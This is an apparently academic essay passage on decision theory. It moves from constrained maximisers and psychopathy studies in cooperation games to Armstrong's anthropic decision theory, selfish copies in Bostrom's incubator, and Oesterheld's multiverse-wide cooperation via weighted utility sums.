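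With a flexible enough utility function, a CDT agent can act like an FDT agent in every row of the table. If it cares above all about doing what it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to do, it pays or burns the money exactly when a selfish FDT agent would. We can tell from behaviour whether an agent has unusual values or an unusual decision procedure only if we limit what it may care about. Maurice's holidays raised the same problem.

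Whether a selfish CDT agent would choose to change its values depends on whether the other party can respond to the change. Suppose that before the driver questions the agent, we offer it a pill that will make it keep its promises. The agent should take the pill, because doing so raises its chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. It should also take a pill that makes it proud, if the blackmailer hasn't yet made her prediction. But it should refuse a pill that makes it care about its twin, because the pill can't affect what the twin does and will add either one year or five to the agent's sentence. Something other than the agent's CDT reasoning, such as evolution or Schwarz's designer, would have to make it care about its twin.

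### Constrained maximisers and evolution

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a different solution for selfish people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" always makes the best reply to what others do. A "constrained maximiser" takes no interest in other people's welfare either, but she cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles this proposal, and Yudkowsky and Soares list a later article by Gauthier among FDT's forerunners. But a constrained maximiser only needs to recognise that her partner is disposed to cooperate, even if he doesn't run her algorithm or share her values.

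How well this works depends on how often people misjudge each other. Using Schwarz's prison terms, let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and both stay silent, and let q be the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other meetings both players confess and serve five years. A constrained maximiser saves four years when she finds a partner like herself and serves five extra when someone fools her. A straightforward maximiser saves five years each time he fools someone. So constrained maximisers do better if

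4rp − 5(1 − r)q > 5rq

which simplifies to p/q > 5/(4r). If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If only a tenth are, the ratio must be above 12.5.

Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. One of his examples is a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. Schwarz takes Parfit's side when he says Donald would be better off if he were known to be irrational.

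Evolution can also produce cooperation among agents who don't reason about it. Schwarz recommends Skyrms's book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which models how strategies spread when the agents who use them do well. One theme is that cooperation can spread if cooperators tend to meet each other. The same prison terms illustrate this if we treat fewer years as greater success. Suppose a fraction f of agents always meet their own type and the rest meet partners at random. If cooperators are rare, they serve 1 × f + 10 × (1 − f) years on average, while defectors serve about five. Cooperators therefore spread if f is above 5/9. Once almost everyone cooperates, defectors can't spread if f is above 1/5.

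In a model like this, the strategy spreads because of what it makes agents do, regardless of whether they cooperate out of concern, out of pride in keeping their word, or because of their decision procedure. So we can't infer from the success of cooperation which of these evolved in people.

### What people with psychopathic traits do in these games

Schwarz's proposal implies that people with little concern for others should behave differently in these dilemmas. Psychologists have tested something close to this by studying psychopathic traits, which include callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. They usually treat these traits as a matter of degree.

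In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) gave a questionnaire to 448 male students, then recruited 31 men from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each man played 40 rounds with the same partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2.5 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one defected, he got 5 and his partner got nothing.

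The high scorers' odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of the low scorers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.47, so the result is compatible with no difference or a large one. When a partner had just cooperated, high scorers defected 42% of the time and low scorers 45%. When a partner had just defected, high scorers retaliated 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. Balbuena and colleagues report this last difference as highly significant, but their test overstates the evidence because it counts rounds rather than people, and each man's choices tend to resemble one another.

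The stakes were also low, since each point was worth one cent and both groups won about 74 points on average. More importantly, even a completely selfish player can have a reason to cooperate over 40 rounds with the same partner, so a low defection rate is weak evidence of concern for that partner.

Balbuena and colleagues also ran a simulation in which strategies spread if they earned more points than average. They based one strategy on the high scorers' rates of defection and another on the low scorers'. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, began with 5% of the population and eliminated both. The researchers then replaced tit-for-tat with a version that defected without provocation 15% of the time and left 15% of its partner's defections unpunished. The high scorers' strategy eliminated this version and the low scorers' strategy in all 50 runs.

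Balbuena and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 24 male psychopathic patients defected more often than 24 men from the general population. Their opponent was a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row, so a player who defected every other round would never face retaliation. With the students' payoffs, he would average 3.75 points per round, compared with 2.5 for always cooperating. The patients' frequent defection could therefore show that they were selfish and had learned how to exploit the computer.

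In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (2021), Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues had prisoners play a prisoner's dilemma and three other games. According to Balbuena and colleagues' summary, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores cooperated less, returned fewer favours and were more willing to take bribes. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* (2019), Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth put 190 students into small groups, some with only low scorers and others split evenly between high and low scorers. The groups with more high scorers cooperated less.

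Single-round games are a better test of concern, because nobody can retaliate later. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* reports that violent offenders with more psychopathic traits cooperated less in such games, but found no such link in its control group. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men, psychopathy scores didn't predict how prisoners played single-round games or divided money, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The literature is mixed. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites one early study that found no link between psychopathic traits and defection among men, and a later one that found a link only among men.

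Gunschera, Brazil and Driessen combined such studies in a series of meta-analyses, *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*. They found that people with more psychopathic traits tend to cooperate less, but found no difference in how much they considered others' ability to retaliate. Whether psychopathic traits went with higher or lower winnings depended on the game. There is little evidence about offenders in particular. The review *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* searched 807 studies and found only 16 that met its criteria.

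The ultimatum game is closer to Donald's situation. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish CDT agent accepts any amount above zero. Suppose instead that he values an outcome at his own money minus s times the other player's. If she offers him $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 − 8s, so he rejects the offer if s is above 0.25.

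Studies of psychopathic traits in this game have produced conflicting results. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* describes two of them. In an experiment by Osumi and Ohira, people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted more unfair offers than others did. In one by Koenigs and colleagues, "primary" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative, punished unfair offers unusually often, while "secondary" psychopaths, who are more impulsive, did not. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* lists only six primary and six secondary psychopaths in the second experiment, compared with 22 other offenders, so one or two unusual people could have produced the result.

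### Lack of concern or lack of control

Several findings suggest that people with psychopathic traits know what others expect of them but care less about it. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and abnormal performance was 0.16 for tasks about moral decisions and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Correlations of this size account for less than 3% of the variation between people, so most people with psychopathic traits seem to understand moral principles about as well as anyone else. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they would choose but not in what they judged to be right.

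*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* links the traits to a weaker wish to avoid guilt. Balbuena and colleagues also describe brain-imaging experiments by James Rilling and colleagues, in which high scorers were less averse to having their cooperation go unreturned. When they defected, they showed less activity in two brain regions that the researchers associate with guilt. Inferring an emotion from brain activity is risky, so the imaging adds only a little to the evidence from choices.

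Other researchers emphasise learning and control. Some trace psychopathy to a region at the front of the brain that helps people represent how good or bad an outcome would be. They point out that psychopathic people perform like patients with damage to this region on several tasks, including one where people must stop making a response that used to earn a reward. Someone with this problem might want the same things as other people but keep doing what no longer works. But researchers also disagree about whether poor impulse control is a central feature of psychopathy, as Gillespie, Lee and colleagues note in their review of 21 studies of people's ability to hold back a response.

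The game experiments fit a lack of concern somewhat better. If psychopathic people generally had trouble learning from punishment, we would expect them to take less account of retaliation, which Gunschera and colleagues didn't find. But someone can understand that a partner will retaliate and still fail to stop himself from defecting. Balbuena and colleagues found that high scorers retaliated more, but didn't interview the players about their motives, so the extra retaliation could have been a deliberate deterrent, a taste for revenge or a loss of temper.

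As in Egan's case, the right advice depends on what psychopathy is. If a man lacks concern for others but reasons well, a decision theory can use his utility function as it stands. With w at 0, CDT recommends confessing whether or not his partner is a twin, and FDT recommends staying silent if his partner is an exact twin. Even CDT may recommend cooperating if he will meet the same partner many times and the partner retaliates. Telling him to care more isn't advice about how to get what he wants. He might have a selfish reason to become more trustworthy, as the traveller in the desert does, but only where other people can detect the change.

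If his problem is learning, his utilities may be ordinary and his beliefs out of date. He needs clear and immediate information about which acts now lead to punishment. His decision theory doesn't need to change, and caring more about other people wouldn't correct his beliefs.

An agent that can't reliably control its later choices needs a different kind of plan. Suppose a man values an evening at a bar at 10, but a fight there would reduce that value by 50, and he has a 40% chance of getting into one whatever he resolves beforehand. He can't reliably choose to go and stay calm, so the expected value of going is 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −10. Staying at home is worth 0, so he should stay at home. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend this, whether he cares only about himself or also about the people he might hit. A sophisticated agent, which plans around its own later choices, would treat the risk of a fight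 as a fact about the situation.

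## Copies of one agent who care differently about one another

Nick Bostrom devised a case in which an agent, unlike the prisoners in the twin dilemma, doesn't know whether it has a copy. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person. On tails it creates two identical people and puts them in separate, identical cells. Nobody inside can tell how the coin landed. The machine then offers each person a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails.

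The copies reason identically from the same information, so on tails they both buy or both refuse. If they follow UDT, they choose the policy that looked best before the toss, and the highest price they should pay depends on how they feel about each other.

### What the ticket is worth

For an agent who cares about the total gain of everyone the machine creates, buying loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. The policy of buying is worth

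0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so the agent should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. An agent who cares about the average gain counts the two tails winnings as one. For this agent the policy is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x, and the highest price is 1/2.

A third agent wants only to be ahead of its copy, so its utility is its own gain minus its copy's, with a missing copy's gain counted as zero. On tails both copies win the same amount and neither gets ahead. On heads the agent loses x. A policy of buying is therefore worth −0.5x, and the agent refuses at any positive price. Like the spiteful twins in the prisoner's dilemma, these copies can't gain by acting alike.

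Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, derives the prices of 2/3 and 1/2 and adds some other agents. Someone devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, also pays up to 2/3, because on tails both copies put their winnings into the same cause. (Armstrong has a machine without feelings sell the tickets, since a true altruist would otherwise count the seller's profit too.)

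An agent who averages over a wider population has a break-even price between the two prices. If n other people exist however the coin lands, the break-even price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50 cents when n is 0, about 65 cents when n is 10, and just under 67 cents when n is a million. In a large population, one extra person hardly changes the number the agent divides by, so two copies' winnings count for almost twice as much as one copy's.

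### Whether the probability of tails must come first

These calculations use only the 50% chance that the coin lands tails, not the probability that a person in a cell should give to tails, which philosophers dispute. They usually discuss it through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should still give tails a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" think she should give heads 1/3 and tails 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, treats this as a question about how evidence about one's own position should change one's beliefs about the world. He notes that halfers disagree about how to extend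 their view to other cases.

An agent who starts from one of these probabilities must also decide whether to count its copy's ticket. Under CDT it counts only its own, because it can't cause its copy to buy, while under EDT it counts both. An agent who cares about the total would pay up to these prices.

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Two of the four combinations give the same price, so, as Armstrong points out, we can't work out the agent's probability or its decision theory from its bets. The thirder who follows EDT counts the extra person twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. She therefore buys at 75 cents, which loses 75 cents on heads and gains a total of 50 cents on tails. By her own standard, she loses 12.5 cents on average.

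Armstrong argues against using probability here. If we run the incubator 1,000 times, it will create about 1,500 people, of whom about 1,000 will be in a world where the coin landed tails. If everyone guesses tails, about two-thirds of the people will be right, but they will be right in only about half of the runs. Some philosophers defend the thirder's figure by showing that anyone who bets at other odds will lose money, but Armstrong replies that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much the copies value each other's winnings.

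He also shows how an agent's values can be mistaken for its beliefs. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving a threat, in which case 1,000 people will ever live instead of 100. An agent who cares about average gain can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives and one that pays $1 if a separate coin lands heads. The first ticket is worth 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005. The coin ticket is worth 0.5 × (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/100) = 0.00275, over five times as much. The agent prefers the coin ticket because a dollar raises the average more when fewer people share it, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent expects extinction.

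Philosophers who think the probability must come first can reply that Armstrong has changed the subject, because a woman who wakes in a cell may wonder how the coin landed even if nobody sells her a ticket. Dai raises a related worry in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). If halfers and thirders really differ in their preferences, as UDT implies, it is unclear where those preferences come from. Many accounts also treat belief as independent of desire from the start. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), for instance, defines a theory of self-locating belief as one whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's utility function. If we took each agent's highest price as its probability of tails, our first three agents would have probabilities of 2/3, 1/2 and 0 for the same coin.

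This is a fair objection to any claim that Armstrong has told Beauty what to believe. But it doesn't affect the prices for agents who care about the total or the average, because those prices depend only on the coin's 50% chance of landing tails, which halfers and thirders both accept. It matters more for a selfish agent, who cares only about her own ticket, so we might expect her to pay exactly her probability of tails.

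### Anthropic Decision Theory

Armstrong describes his Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) as the version of UDT and FDT for agents who are unsure which person they are. For identical copies, he relies on three principles.

1. An agent can commit its later self to a decision, unless the later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. Before the experiment, a Beauty who cares about the total can therefore fix her price at 2/3.
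2. The history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. The incubator's people have no earlier self, but they should choose as if they had one.
3. Agents should make the same decision in two situations if the set-up, the possible joint decisions and everyone's utilities for them are the same. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish copies, who want different things and so have no earlier self that could commit them both.

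Armstrong admits that a defender of CDT could reject the third principle, because it relies on the copies' choices matching. He replies that even CDT agents would want everyone else to follow it. This reply is weak, because a selfish CDT prisoner also wants her twin to stay silent but confesses anyway.

ADT then extends these results to agents who aren't identical. A "linking" restricts which joint decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if both agents, believing it, act in a way that makes it true. Two copies' belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming, but a belief that they will choose differently is not, because they will choose alike even if they believe it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that assumption.

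This partly solves FDT's problem with linking the choices of agents whose utilities differ. Suppose the incubator's people all serve one cause, but each has a 50% chance of valuing the ticket at 5 cents more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. If the ticket costs less than about 67 cents or more than about 72 cents, they can safely assume that they will all decide alike. Between those prices, the assumption would lead people who like the colour to buy and the others to refuse, so it isn't self-confirming. Their choices are therefore linked wherever the difference in their values is too small to affect the decision. Armstrong leaves open how agents should divide the gains when they prefer different linkings, which was Anna and Boris's problem with their fish.

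### What a selfish copy should pay

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) argued that selfish copies should pay up to 1/2. A selfish agent who buys loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, whatever her copy gets. An agent who cares about the average has the same utilities, so by the third principle the two agents should pay the same price.

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a writer called Beluga argues for 2/3 instead. Beluga supposes that a gnome already lives in each of the two cells before the toss, and that neither knows which cell the machine will use on heads. When a gnome sees a person appear, it adopts that person's goals. A person is certain to appear in its cell on tails but has an even chance of appearing there on heads, so the gnome's probability of tails rises to 2/3. It should therefore advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. The gnome existed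 before the toss, so it faces no puzzle about its own existence, and it has all the information the person has.

In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong accepts both prices, each for a different kind of selfishness. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A "physically selfish" Beauty cares only about the particular person she is, so she has no stake in the result if the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty would count a lone Snow White as herself, because their minds are identical. On tails, both kinds of Beauty care only about their own ticket.

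| Result | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty's utility from buying | Psychologically selfish Beauty's utility from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The gnome argument applies to the physically selfish Beauty because a gnome in an empty cell has nobody to care about. A commenter on Beluga's post changes the story so that this gnome adopts the goals of the nearest person, which lowers the price to 1/2.

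The distinction also matters for Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physics leaves open whether the universe is small or vast, but the philosopher bets at enormous odds that it is vast because he would then be more likely to exist. Suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the vast one a trillion trillion. Armstrong thinks a philosopher who cares about the total gain can reasonably bet at a trillion trillion to one, since that many copies will win if he is right. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher would accept only even odds, but by his own table this is true only of a psychologically selfish one. A physically selfish philosopher would bet at the same odds as one who cares about the total gain.

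Beluga later makes the case for the lower price too. In the discussion of the post, he imagines a selfish person who thinks that if the coin had landed differently, whoever was in her cell would not have been her. She regards that person as no more herself than the person in the next cell, so she sees no reason to pay more than 1/2. Another commenter replies that her price would jump to 2/3 if someone told her which cell she was in, even though the cell number doesn't affect the payoff. Someone could exploit this by buying a ticket from her for 55 cents before she learns the number and selling it back to her for 65 cents afterwards. She would lose 10 cents however the coin landed and whichever cell she was in, unless she foresaw the second trade or stuck to her original price.

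Dai's objection to the price of 1/2 is more general. Suppose we toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if a selfish agent must choose like someone who averages over everybody she might be, she considers only the people who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, their average gain is 1 − x on heads and their average loss is x on tails, so she pays at most 50 cents. Such an agent would change her odds only when evidence ruled out a possible world. Dai adds that in an infinite universe, where every observation happens somewhere, she would never learn anything. Armstrong answers that averaging over all 100 people gives the right price of 99 cents, and that an agent who averages over fewer must allow for how likely each group was to hear "heads". This resolves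 the example, but matching selfish agents to averagers then requires more care than the original argument took.

Both definitions of selfishness are arithmetically sound, but they rest on different assumptions about who Beauty would have been if the coin had landed the other way. People could use the ordinary notion of selfishness without settling that question.

### Why a selfish agent would want to change

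Armstrong says that telling a selfish agent which room she is in changes her utility as well as her information. Before she is told, she cares about both people she might be, but afterwards she cares only about the one she is. Her values are indexical, meaning they refer to "me", and who that is depends on where she finds herself.

Dai gives an example in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*. An agent is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to become either copy. It then expects 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser is generous and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But a selfish chooser will take the 1 unit, so the agent should change its values before the copying, if it can. The selfish CDT prisoner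 in the last section had no reason to take a pill that would make her care about her twin, but this agent has a reason to change its values because both copies will inherit the change.

Dai considers two ways to make the change. The agent could freeze its values by replacing "me" with a fixed description of the person it is now. It would still favour that person but would stop adjusting this preference as it learned more. Or it could rewind its values to what they were before it learned anything about who it was, and would then no longer be selfish. (The distant agents in the next section rewind further, to before they know their own values.) Dai doesn't think it is clear which people should choose. He suggests that someone might keep an unstable decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien.

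An agent loses something whether it keeps its indexical values or rewinds them. Suppose that two copies of an agent are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller. If the agent has indexical values, each copy wants the dose for itself. If the agent rewound its values before it was copied, neither copy minds which of them gets the dose. Many people would think that rewinding had removed the agent's ordinary concern for its own pain, rather than corrected an error.

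A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* argues that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, so failing to do so is irrational. The commenter compares this failure to impatience that makes people reverse their plans, a conflict between one person's selves at different times. *Updateless Decision Theory* presents such conflicts, including repeatedly snoozing an alarm, as the problem UDT was meant to solve.

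The comparison works well for an agent still waiting to be copied, since it stands to gain from the commitment, but less well for the incubator's people. Beluga points out that they can't ask what price they should have committed to, because they didn't exist before the toss. Under Armstrong's second principle, they should act as if they had, but a selfish person who already knows she is the chooser gets nothing for her generosity.

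### What UDT's utility function leaves out

UDT's formula assigns a single utility to each outcome o, which is a complete history of the world. Consider the history in which both copies exist and the one in cell 1 gets the painkiller. For a selfish agent, this history is good if she is in cell 1 and bad if she is in cell 2. No single number can represent both attitudes. Dai therefore says that UDT deals with indexical values only by using a kind of utility function that assumes the agent has none.

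UDT doesn't require an agent to value its copies equally, however. Suppose that the person created on heads always goes in cell 1. An agent could decide in advance that a dollar in cell 2 matters k times as much as a dollar in cell 1. Buying the ticket is then worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 + k)(1 − x), and the highest price is

(1 + k)/(2 + k)

This is 2/3 when k is 1, 3/5 when k is 0.5, and 1/2 when k is 0. When k is −1, the agent refuses at any positive price. A UDT agent can therefore match every price given so far for copies, from full concern to spite, as long as the weights don't depend on what it observes.

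But fixed weights don't make an agent selfish. If k is 0, the person in cell 2 cares only about the person in cell 1 and would give that person her winnings if she could, whereas a selfish person would keep them. One reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that an agent needs no detailed description of itself, because its values could point to whichever individual they are in, much as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer stores there. This explains how people can be selfish without being born knowing who they are. It doesn't help UDT, because if we copy the agent, the same pointer refers to a different person in each cell. UDT can use the pointer only once somebody has decided what it refers to in every possible world.

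UDT can use any coherent utility function over complete histories, including a cruel or bizarre one, but it can't use "as much as possible for me, whoever I turn out to be". CDT and EDT can use that goal because they can treat "tails, and I am in cell 1" and "tails, and I am in cell 2" as separate outcomes with separate utilities. They then need a probability for each, which brings back the dispute between halfers and thirders.

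At any one moment, a selfish copy can rank lotteries as consistently as the man who was indifferent to Tuesday pain did on Monday. Her indexical values are incoherent only if coherence also requires that an agent wouldn't want to replace its values. A defender of UDT would need this further requirement to exclude indexical values and maintain that UDT still accepts every coherent utility function. Researchers are still studying the requirement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

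## Distant agents who all maximise one sum of their utilities

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* proposes a single policy for agents who, unlike the incubator's copies, want quite different things. He thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason about decisions much as we do but are too far away for us ever to affect or hear from. Some of them may care about what happens here, just as some of us care about what happens there. Each agent can therefore help the others' causes, and can take its own decision to help as evidence that they are helping too. This applies Hofstadter's superrationality to agents who will never meet. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

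### Three units or five

Suppose one agent wants less suffering and lives where little suffering is left. Another wants more art and lives where there is plenty of art but a great deal of suffering. Each can produce either 3 units of what it values or 5 units of what the other values, so each gets 3 units if both serve themselves and 5 if both serve each other. Like the game between the tea-drinker and the coffee-drinker, this example doesn't need a common scale for the two agents' utilities.

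Neither agent can affect the other's choice, so under CDT both should serve themselves. For an EDT agent, let p be the probability that the other agent switches given that the EDT agent does, and q the probability that the other switches given that the EDT agent doesn't. Switching is worth 5p and not switching is worth 3 + 5q, so switching is better only if p − q is above 0.6. If the agents were certain to choose alike, p − q would be 1 and the EDT agent should switch. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, p − q is only 0.5 and it should serve itself.

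In a large universe, the effect on any one agent's chance of cooperating can be much smaller. Oesterheld points out that if an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect 10 million more of them to do so. Suppose there are a billion suffering-reducers and a billion art-lovers, and that a suffering-reducer benefits from any reduction in suffering, wherever it happens. If her switching raises everyone's chance of switching by one percentage point, she gains 50 million units from the 10 million more art-lovers who switch, but loses 30 million from the 10 million more suffering-reducers who also switch. Her net gain is about 20 million units, as the 3 units she gives up by switching are negligible.

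If her choice raises the chance for other suffering-reducers by two points and for art-lovers by only one, she loses 60 million units and gains 50 million, so she shouldn't switch. With equal numbers of each kind, she should switch only if her choice affects the chance for art-lovers at least 0.6 times (the same figure as before) as much as it affects the chance for agents like her. Having more agents of both kinds doesn't relax this condition.

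*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) builds a formal model with a similar condition. An agent multiplies what each other type would give it by how common it thinks that type is, and multiplies what its own type would give up by how common it thinks its own type is. In our example, if everyone is certain to choose alike, switching benefits the agent only when it thinks the other type makes up more than 37.5% of the population.

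### Opposed values and different acts

The proposal doesn't help agents whose values are directly opposed. Suppose a third agent dislikes art exactly as much as the art-lover likes it. This agent and the art-lover, like the spiteful twins, can't both gain by coordinating. If we give their utilities equal weight, the sum is the same for every outcome. If we give them unequal weights, maximising the sum is the same as maximising the utility of the agent with more weight.

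Agents who disagree on one issue can still gain if they agree on another. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it wasteful that some charities campaign for gun control while others campaign against it. If each side redirected the same amount of money to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries, the balance on gun control wouldn't change and that cause would benefit.

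Agents who maximise the same sum will often do different things, because each does whatever adds most to the sum from where it is. Under equal weights, our art-lover reduces suffering, but another art-lover, who can make 6 units of art or reduce suffering by 5 units, should make art. Oesterheld adds that an agent should even help those who can never help it, because its choice may also be evidence about whether agents it can't help will help it.

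Of the cases so far, this comes closest to one policy for agents with different values, but it doesn't contradict the proof that agents with opposite utilities can't share a single best option. Each agent has a reason to adopt the sum only if it expects to get more of what it originally wanted by doing so. An agent who wants only its own pleasure has no such reason, because distant agents can't give it any pleasure.

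### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld argues that agents who give others' utilities some weight but still favour their own waste opportunities. If two such agents are in similar positions, and each can give the other slightly more utility than it can produce for itself, neither will do so and both end up with less. Oesterheld had no general proof of this claim, but Treutlein gives one for agents whose utilities are sums of what each agent contributes separately, provided that the trade-offs each agent faces change smoothly.

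In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They live in different places, and each can spend on either person's projects. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's projects adds 1 to her utility. Spending y units on Bob's projects in one place adds √(2y) to his utility, so his projects have diminishing returns there. If both spend everything on their own projects, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

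Suppose an agent counts Bob's utility w times as much as Alice's. The last unit it spends on Bob adds 1/√(2y) to his utility, so it should stop when w/√(2y) = 1, or y = w²/2. The table compares four ways of choosing.

| How they choose | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on himself | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves only itself | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice gives Bob a weight of 1, Bob gives himself 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
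| Both give Bob a weight of 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

When they use different weights, Bob spends too much on himself, where further spending does little good, and Alice spends too little on him. If they both use a weight of 2, Bob does just as well and Alice gains one unit.

The result doesn't cover every kind of value. Someone who cares about the average happiness of everyone in the universe can't add up what each agent contributes. Someone who wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere can't either, because a second proof adds nothing. Agents with such values would also have to coordinate who does what, which is hard without communicating.

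### Where the weights could come from

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two conditions, a compromise's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights. The first condition is that the compromise and all the individual preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The second is that whenever everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, the compromise also ranks it at least as high. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Oesterheld notes that it even allows an agent to put all the weight on itself.

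*A fungibility theorem* presents a related result of Armstrong's that doesn't assume the compromise already has a utility function. It considers someone who cares about several things, such as her family's welfare, everyone's welfare and the survival of civilisation, but has no settled way to trade them off. Each policy gives her an expected amount of each. If she can choose between any two policies at random, the achievable combinations form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy, which she can't improve in one respect without making it worse in another, lies on the outer edge of this shape. We can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two values) that touches the edge at that point and has the whole shape on one side. Its slope gives a weight for each value, and the policy maximises the weighted sum.

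This means that suitable weights exist for each Pareto-optimal policy, but we have to choose the policy before we can work them out. Readers point out in the comments that an efficient way of choosing needn't use the same weights for every set of options. One of their examples is the Nash bargaining solution in the last row of the table, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, and both behave as if Bob's utility had a weight of 1.92. If Bob had started with 10 units instead of 5, the weight would have been 2.72.

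Adding up everyone's utilities requires putting them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can make the agreement bad for some agents. One option is to set each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who agreed to this with a beggar would have to devote about half her resources to the beggar's wishes and would get little in return. Another option is to adjust the scales so that everyone's utilities vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein constructs a case in which this also leaves someone worse off than having no agreement. One player can give up 1 unit to give another player 3. The second player's only alternative to what she already does would hurt them both, so she has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities vary equally, so the method gives them equal weight and requires the first player to make the sacrifice.

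Bargaining avoids this, because the Nash solution never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement. The solution also doesn't depend on how we scale utilities. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, the product of gains becomes ten times as large for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Distant agents can't bargain, but Treutlein thinks many of them could independently find a solution with simple, plausible axioms.

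They would also need to agree on what happens if they reach no agreement. Treutlein considers an outcome in which each agent serves itself, and another in which each threatens to do whatever would most improve its bargaining position. The bargain based on threats can leave an agent worse off than if everybody had served themselves. Some agents might also do better by leaving to form a smaller group. When utilities add up across agents, there is always some agreement that no group would want to leave, as long as a group's members expect the worst from efficient outsiders. But if they expect outsiders to go back to serving themselves, there may be no such agreement, because two agents who cooperate can harm a third.

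### When agents disagree about the facts

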